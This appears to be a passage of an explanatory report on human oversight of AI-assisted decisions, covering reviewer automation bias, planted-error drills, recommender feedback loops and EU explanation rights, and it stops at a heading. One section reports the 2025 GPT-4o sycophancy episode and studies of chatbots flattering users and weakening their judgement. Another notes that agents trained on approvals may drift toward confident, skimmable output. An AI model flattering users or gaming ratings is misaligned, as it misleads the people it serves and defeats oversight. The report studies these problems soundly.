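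The researchers told all participants at the start that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from nine correct answers on the first ten sounds to six on the next ten, five on the ten after that and none on the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first and could revise their answer afterwards.

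Participants were right 81 per cent of the time on the first ten sounds, which was worse than the AI, and 58 per cent of the time on the last ten. Judging the sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. On the last ten sounds, people who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's final answers got worse because they gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment.

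Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Participants also had little evidence that the AI was getting worse, since they received no outcome feedback and a drop from nine right answers to six means only three more errors in ten sounds. The last block combined a useless AI with a mismatched picture, so the trial can't separate their effects. Real faults may also be subtler than a fall to zero within 40 cases.

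Judging first may have helped with the meals but not with the heart sounds because the meal screen gave people a way to check the AI. It listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so someone who had already spotted potatoes in the photograph could see that they were missing from the list. With the heart sounds, a person who heard a murmur where the AI reported a normal heart had only their own hearing to set against a system with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled three forcing rules, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of judging first.

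### Faults that show up only across many decisions

The participants' answers were a clearer warning that the AI had changed than their comments were. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, so participants, who were right 58 per cent of the time, must have overruled it equally often. On the first ten, they overruled it at most 29 per cent of the time, which would require them to have corrected all of its errors (10 per cent of cases) and wrongly rejected its answer in another 19 per cent. Their rate of disagreement therefore at least doubled, although most of them never remarked that the AI had changed.

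Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. Suppose nurses normally override one discharge date in ten, and a fault raises this to one in five. A nurse with 30 patients would go from about three overrides in a morning to about six, but chance alone would produce six or more about one morning in 14. If a hospital pooled the lists of 20 such nurses, overrides would rise from about 60 to about 120, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many false scores one at a time, and a pooled count of their corrections might have revealed the common cause.

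Pooling works only if reviewers still disagree with the software when it is wrong. If everyone on a ward accepts every date, the rate of disagreement will stay at zero even if the software gets worse.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that cognitive forcing makes reviewers think harder but doesn't fix the basic problem, which is that the software explains only the option it recommends and gives them little help with the alternatives. Miller proposes that the software show the evidence for and against each option instead of making a recommendation.

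For the man with pneumonia, the screen would then list points for and against each date without recommending one. For Thursday, it might list a normal temperature and no history of heart failure in favour, and his age and a low oxygen reading against. For Saturday, it might list two more days of observation in favour and the risk of a ward infection against. The nurse would have to weigh these herself, and she might be more likely to add the stairs to the list than to challenge a date that already looks settled.

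Bansal and colleagues found that people were no more accurate when they saw arguments for the AI's two most likely answers. But the AI's preferred answer stayed on the screen, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of leaving it out.

Showing the evidence without the software's verdict has a drawback when the software is better at the task than the reviewer. People were far worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, so withholding its verdict would have left the decision to the less accurate judge. Reviewers also have more to read, and a nurse with thirty patients may not have time.

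### Drills with planted errors

An institution can test whether its reviewers catch errors by deliberately inserting some. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), an opinion piece prompted by the heart-sound trial, recommends that executives who count human review as a safeguard insert known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes cases with known wrong answers in the training that a competent overseer needs.

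Drills would also give reviewers prompt outcome feedback, because whoever planted the error knows the right answer. A hospital can't know on Tuesday whether Thursday is the right date for a patient. But it can delete "heart failure" from the copy of his record that the software reads, let the software compute a date from that copy, and see whether the nurse notices the error. She would learn the same morning whether she had caught it. The hospital would have to cancel the false date before the pharmacy or the transport desk acted on it.

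Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If the software is wrong about one patient in 100 and the hospital adds three false dates per 100, the nurse will see errors about four times as often. She may then become too suspicious of the correct dates. The hospital also has to count the correct dates she rejects, since a nurse who rejected every date would catch every planted error.

Measuring how well one person catches errors takes a long time. If a nurse catches six out of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent, but at two planted errors a week, that would take almost a year. A ward can measure its nurses as a group much sooner.

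The planted errors also need to resemble the ones that do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a score based on obvious typing mistakes would be a poor measure of it. Some planted errors should be cases where the software fails to give an alert, which extra training did not help students notice in Skitka's simulator.

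### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should treat the needs of the person who oversees an AI agent as seriously as the agent's abilities. An agent carries out a task in many steps and asks a person to approve some of those steps. Requests may arrive faster than the person can assess them, and she may start to approve them without reading. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires.

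They describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system has done well and train it accordingly. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, which makes careful review even less likely.

Their position paper reports no new experiment. It collects possible remedies from research on automation and adds some of its own. One is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the machine's, the rule that failed in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, and they point out that breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and later audits keep working when a reviewer's judgement is already flagging. A rule that asks a tired reviewer to think harder depends on that same judgement.

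Other remedies are organisational. Reviewers should regularly do the task without the machine to preserve their skill, and they should not benefit personally from approving its output. Managers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If the reports about targets at naviHealth are right, its case managers needed this change more than they needed a new interface.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. Reviewers may have stopped checking if they spend less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same, or if they miss planted errors. The paper proposes giving them a break, a change of task or retraining. It warns, however, that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. A nurse who knows that her manager times her reviews can also leave each record open for a minute without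 reading it.

Research on oversight offers little guidance on which of these measures work in an ordinary workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the field as mostly conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Those studies tend to give participants enough time, which the nurse lacks. As it is, she can check only five of her thirty dates before the round, and most of these measures would take up some of her time.

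The nurse could reserve her attention for the cases that need it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the software act without approval within set limits and using automatic checks for anything that requires no judgement. If the hospital exempted ten patients with routine recoveries, the nurse could check a quarter of the remaining dates instead of a sixth, but any mistake among the ten would reach the patient without a nurse having looked at it.

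## Does feedback from users make a recommendation system less harmful?

Feedback from users makes a recommendation system less harmful only if the harm affects the feedback. A click or a minute of viewing shows that something held a person's attention, but not whether the person was glad of it later. No reviewer checks a video feed before the user sees it, so the user's own behaviour is the main thing that can correct it.

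### How a recommender learns from its users

About 42 million daily users of X, formerly Twitter, write some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user, ranks them and mixes in advertisements. Advertisers pay for attention, so the company wants to keep users entertained. Entertainment is too vague a goal for ranking posts, so the software predicts *engagement*, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watching time.

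*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Twitter's recommendation system used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Lingering is an *implicit* signal, which people send without meaning to, while pressing "like" or "not interested" is an *explicit* one. Platforms receive far more implicit signals, because everyone who uses a feed sends them all the time.

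A small example shows what can happen when software keeps learning from clicks. Suppose it shows two videos equally often at first. People click on video A 60 per cent of the time they see it and on video B 50 per cent of the time. After each round, the software multiplies each video's exposure by its click rate and rescales the two so that they add up to 100 per cent. After *n* rounds, A's share of the exposure is:

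0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ)

Suppose also that 20 per cent of people who are shown A are glad of it afterwards, compared with 40 per cent for B.

| Rounds | A's share of exposure | Clicks per 100 showings | Glad viewers per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 57.1 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 86% | 58.6 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 59.7 | 20.5 |

A modest difference in clicks gives A almost the whole feed. Clicks rise throughout, so the platform's figures improve, while fewer and fewer people are glad of what they saw. The last column has no effect on the others. If the software multiplied exposure by the share of glad viewers instead, B would hold 99.9 per cent after ten rounds.

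Real recommenders learn each user's tastes separately and keep trying out new items, so one video rarely takes over like this. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) builds a fuller mathematical model of the loop between ranking and behaviour, and argues that ranking for engagement fuels misinformation and polarisation.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

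Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement ranking shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

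The newest-first set already reflects whom people choose to follow, so any extra anger in the ranked set comes from the ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
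| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, but they liked the political tweets chosen by the ranking less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and a company could easily mistake that extra time for satisfaction.

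People's survey answers may not reflect what they want either. Someone may enjoy a furious argument and be reluctant to admit it, which is one reason economists have tended to trust behaviour more. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they were surveyed at a single moment, so the results don't show that the ranking made anyone more hostile in the long term. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram rankings by Guess and colleagues, which found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

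*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but among posts from those accounts, the ranking tended to favour those expressing values the user cared less about (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

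Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values, but their replies matched those values much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that went against theirs. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who replies to argue with a post sends the software a strong signal to show more posts like it.

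This account fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it experimentally, and they had few replies to work with. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent, or about 65, were replies.

### Do the "not interested" buttons work?

A user who doesn't want his clicks to decide everything can tell the software so directly. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether this helped on YouTube. Their employer, the non-profit Mozilla, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. For each volunteer, the extension chose at random what the button did. It sent YouTube one of four messages or, for a comparison group, nothing at all. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected. Mozilla reports how many of these unwanted recommendations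 each message prevented:

| Message sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A person who pressed "Not interested" would therefore still get 89 of every 100 similar videos they would have got otherwise. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3 per cent of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls had made no difference, although people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer.

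The test assumed that someone who rejects one video doesn't want similar ones. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that a single press of a button perhaps should not suppress a whole topic. YouTube objected more strongly, telling Gizmodo that its controls deliberately do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. That policy may be sensible for politics, but it is less convincing when a man recovering from pneumonia wants to stop seeing videos about people dying of it.

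A recent audit of TikTok produced better results. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on the mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history onto new ones. They could then make accounts with the same history behave differently and see how each kind of behaviour changed the feed.

The accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching every video about it. Of the next 200 videos, 38 to 45 per cent were about that topic. For an account with no such interest, 8.5 per cent of videos were about cooking, 1.5 per cent about fitness and 1.5 per cent about sports betting.

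In a first test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of what was shown to copies that kept watching them, 16 per cent for copies that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked each one "Not Interested", which is about what a new account would see. In 15 further runs across all three topics, marking videos worked significantly better than skipping them in ten runs and about as well in the other five.

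TikTok's button probably seems so much more effective than YouTube's partly because the TikTok accounts marked every video on the topic that they saw in a run of 200, whereas a person usually complains once or twice and gives up. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say it didn't work for them.

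Half of the copies then stopped objecting and began watching videos on the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a *relapse* when one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that kept objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

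Someone who starts watching recipes again has probably changed his mind, so a relapse is hardly a fault when the subject is cooking. But a person who goes back to watching betting videos may be trying to stop gambling and have had a bad evening, and the software gets the same signal in both cases.

The example with two videos shows why a single correction wears off. Suppose that after round ten a user presses a button that halves A's exposure relative to B's. A's share drops from 86 to 76 per cent, but if people keep clicking as before, it is back above 86 per cent four rounds later. To make the correction last, the software would have to keep giving the button press more weight than later clicks.

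Findings like these also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the results had changed significantly. The results also depended on small differences in how the artificial users behaved, and data from TikTok suggested that the recommender may not have used explicit actions in some of the tests.

Instagram has since tried a different kind of control, called "Your Algorithm". According to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*, it lists a user's inferred interests and lets the user add or remove topics. This lets users correct a whole topic at once instead of one video at a time. When a reporter added snowboarding for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a clip labeled snowboarding soon appeared,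 but it showed skiing. If the software mislabels videos, removing a topic will leave some of its videos in the feed.

People may also not bother to give feedback. In *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English-speaking users*, Social Media Today doubts that many will, and adds that Instagram has a commercial interest in the recommendations its software makes without their feedback. Gauthier (2026), in *Curating your Feed*, registered a randomised trial that should help settle this. It shows some Instagram users how the feedback tools work, encourages their use, and compares these users' well-being and political attitudes with those of people who got no encouragement. The trial was due to end on 30 September 2026.

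### Notices and the Digital Services Act

Several platforms let users ask why they are seeing a post or an advertisement. A typical answer is that the user watched similar videos or that the post is popular in his country. Such a per-decision explanation could help him correct the feed if it included the signal that mattered. If he learned that he was getting videos about pneumonia because he had watched one to the end, he could delete that video from his history.

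Most such notices are too general for this. "Because you watched similar videos" is true of nearly everything in a personalised feed, so it resembles the empty explanations that Eiband and colleagues tested. In 2018, Andreou and colleagues examined the notices on Facebook advertisements and found that they were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must explain which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. The law does not require a notice on every post. If the platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the part of the screen where the feed appears.

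If the patient knows that "watching time" is a main parameter, he still can't tell which video filled his feed with content about pneumonia, but he does know that the time he spends watching affects what he is shown. Researchers and regulators can also compare the published description with what an audit finds.

Article 38 goes further for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. One such option shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, which Milli and colleagues used as their comparison. Their results suggest that a user who switched to it would see less anger and like the political posts somewhat better, but would get slightly fewer posts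 he wanted overall.

A platform could also fill the unprofiled feed with whatever is popular. Other people's clicks would then determine what a user sees, instead of his own. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes and reposts across X matched users' values less well than the posts those users had liked and reposted themselves, so a popularity-based feed might suit users worse than the personalised one.

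Optional controls and feeds affect only the people who use them. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that few people adopt controls for limiting unwanted content, because the controls are hard to use or don't work well. The platform has little reason to advertise a feed that people spend less time on, and Article 38 does not make it the default.

### How ratings helped to produce a flattering chatbot

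People who ask a chatbot for advice can usually rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating seems like better feedback than a click because the user gives it deliberately, after reading the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI found that relying on these ratings can still cause problems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

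Developers train a model like GPT-4o partly by rewarding it for answers that score well on several measures. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the GPT-4o update added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had helped keep flattery in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

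Ratings could reward flattery. Suppose the man with pneumonia tells a chatbot that he feels fine and asks whether he is right to insist on going home on Thursday. If the chatbot agrees, he may well press thumbs-up. If he is back in the emergency department on Sunday, he is unlikely to change that rating.

Ratings from users also helped the update pass its final checks. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the flattery, and testers were not explicitly told to look for it. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but a sample of users rated the new version well, and the company released it. User ratings can't provide an independent check on a model that developers have trained to earn good ratings.

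Other users exposed the problem within days by complaining about it. They could describe what was wrong in their own words and post examples that others recognised, whereas a thumbs-up only records that somebody liked an answer. The flattery was also embarrassingly crude. A model that agreed with people only slightly too often might never have drawn public complaints.

This account comes mainly from the company, and no outside researcher has measured how much of the flattery came from the ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

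### Do people prefer advice that makes them worse off?

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people in a dispute. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. Then they ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

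People who got sycophantic advice from a chatbot about a conflict became less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. Yet they rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again than people who got more balanced advice. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would pick the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to reconcile.

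The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be why people became less willing to make amends, but they explored the idea only after the fact. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case giving way would not have been an improvement.

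Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic used software to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, over a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could weaken users' judgement, for instance by confirming a false belief, making a moral judgement for the user, or writing a personal message that the user sent unchanged.

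Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality were rare. The researchers estimate that they make up about one in 1,300, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use and carried very little of the risk of distortion. The risk was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

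Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement. They rated conversations lower than ordinary ones when there were signs that they had already acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgement, perhaps because they had begun to regret what they did. But people who seemed to have taken on a false belief and acted on it still rated the chatbot highly.

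These are correlations, and people who seek approval may simply give higher ratings. Few users rate anything, and the software that classified the conversations can make mistakes. Still, the findings of both studies are consistent with the GPT-4o episode, despite the differences in models, users and methods.

### Asking people what they want on reflection

If quick signals mislead, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this on tweets they had already collected. They reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one from Twitter's own ranking, and readers felt happier.

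Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted also showed them fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounts for most of the drop in hostility. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who get what they say they want may therefore hear even less from those who disagree with them. This side effect disappeared when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. They had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

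Platforms already use some feedback of this kind. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms ask users, for example, how interested they are in a post, train models to predict the answers, and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using the platform. But users click far more often than they answer surveys, so clicks still have the most influence.

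The business model is the larger obstacle. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn their money from advertising and need people to see as many advertisements as possible. A ranking that people prefer on reflection may lower revenue if they spend less time with it. The loss need not be large, though. In a study by Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, moving the most hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

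A platform can also make its feed less harmful without learning from users. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one newest-first, and one that lowered the rank of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The third reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers surveyed participants every week, but used this feedback to check the designers' choice rather than as a signal for the software to maximise.

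The timing of a survey matters as much as its wording. A chatbot that advised someone about a quarrel could send a survey a month later about how things turned out. Few people would answer, and those who did might not be typical users. But the ratings in Anthropic's study suggest that people judge some advice more harshly after acting on it.

### Complaints about faults nobody predicted

Testers can only look for faults they have thought of, and only in as many conversations as they have time to run. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them will encounter it every week. If one in 100 of those people complains, the company will get about 500 reports in the first week.

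A company can use such reports without training the model on them, but somebody has to read them and look for a common cause, just as somebody would have had to compare the overrides in Allegheny County. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could therefore investigate negative ratings by hand and leave positive ones out of the training. This would keep much of the ratings' value as a warning and avoid rewarding the model for flattery.

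However, people complain only about harm they notice. If a chatbot persuades a man that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel, he has no complaint. His sister would have one, but she never saw the conversation. To find such cases, a company has to examine conversations that users were happy with, as the researchers at Anthropic did.

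## What do rights to an explanation and to human review give the person affected?

People who lose a loan, a job or a benefit because of software can often demand a reason, and sometimes a fresh decision by a person. These rights help most when the decision rested on a wrong or missing fact that the affected person can correct or supply. In the European Union, however, the strongest of these rights apply only when software decides more or less alone. An organisation that has a person review the software's recommendations may therefore owe the affected person less of an explanation than one that doesn't.

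### What a person needs in order to object

The nurse needs a reason she can check in half a minute. She has the patient's chart, knows the hospital's rules and can change the discharge date herself. The man with pneumonia has none of these advantages, but he knows about the stairs and his daughter.

The woman whose bank gave her a risk score of 0.7 is in a similar position. To contest the refusal, she would need a letter something like this:

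"Our software gave you a risk score of 0.7, and we refuse applicants who score 0.45 or more. The software counted a missed payment in March, reported by your phone company, and debts of 9,000 euros. Without the missed payment, your score would have been 0.4 and we would have approved the loan. No member of staff reviewed the score. If you write to us by 30 June, a loan officer who has the power to approve the loan will reply."

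If she never missed a payment, she now knows which company to ask for a correction. If the bank advertises a more generous limit than 0.45, she can argue that it broke its own rule. She also knows that no person has reviewed her case and whom to ask for a review. A bank employee reviewing the same application would need little of this information, and a chart of feature attributions that suited the employee would leave out the deadline, the source of the data and the limit.

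Even with this letter, she couldn't tell whether the bank discriminates. She would need to know how it treats men with similar finances, and the bank's reasons for one refusal don't include that. A regulator or a group of applicants who pool their letters has a better chance of finding out.

### Rights that depend on the software deciding alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits an organisation from basing a decision *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of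 view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Both provisions depend on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by using a token reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

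The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the gap further in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to judge loan applicants. A bank refused one applicant, who then asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank made decisions.

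If the Court had accepted this argument, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone. The bank had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain it. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

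A high acceptance rate can therefore help to show that the software is effectively deciding, though it is poor evidence of whether reviewers decide well. The Court did not say what percentage would be high enough. The bank staff and recruiters studied by Gaudeul and colleagues ignored much of the AI's advice, so Article 22 would probably not cover real applicants judged in this way, even though the discriminatory AI changed who was chosen.

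SCHUFA has since presented plans for a simpler score based on points for 12 criteria, which people can add up themselves. This is close to what Rudin recommends, and it would largely remove the need for disputes about the explanation. The ruling was probably not the only reason for the change, since consumer groups had criticised the company's secrecy for years.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

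Even when Article 15 clearly applies, it doesn't define "meaningful information". Lawyers argued for years over whether people could demand an explanation of the decision made about them or only a description of the system. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the question in a judgment of 27 February 2025, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

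The Court answered that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual explanation contains.

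The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender does not meet it by sending a plausible reason generated after the decision if its model used something else. The duty to disclose which data it used, and how, should also make it harder for the lender to give some true reasons while omitting others. If the model used an applicant's sex, for example, an accurate account of her data would have to include it.

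The Court did not say which technical methods are faithful enough. A bank could defend either a SHAP share or a counterfactual statement as accurate, although the SHAP share could mislead the woman whose score is 0.7 and the counterfactual would tell her what she needs to know.

Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Justice of the EU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when trade secrets are at stake. A customer may still need a lawyer to benefit from this protection. The Austrian case concerned a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, and the customer had to go back to court after already winning once.

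### The AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, covers many decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss. Article 14 requires the makers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that score loan applicants or select job candidates, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

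Awareness is a low standard, because a direct warning changed little in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. Article 14 also gives the affected person no rights of her own. She can complain to an authority that a bank's oversight is inadequate, but the article doesn't entitle her to have anyone look at her loan again.

Article 86 does give her a right of her own, to demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", so she keeps this right when a reviewer makes the final decision.

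Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and only to systems listed in the Act's third annex, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, but not software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. If the hospital's discharge software is in that group, the man with pneumonia can't use Article 86 to ask for an explanation of the decision about Thursday.

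The EU has also delayed most of its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. It adopted the amending law, the AI part of its "omnibus" of simplifications, on 29 June 2026, according to SCL, a British association for technology law. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Member states had proposed these dates, according to the CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the final law kept both.

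Article 14 therefore doesn't yet bind the makers of credit-scoring software. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also proposed to postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A bank that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

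### The attempt to loosen Article 22

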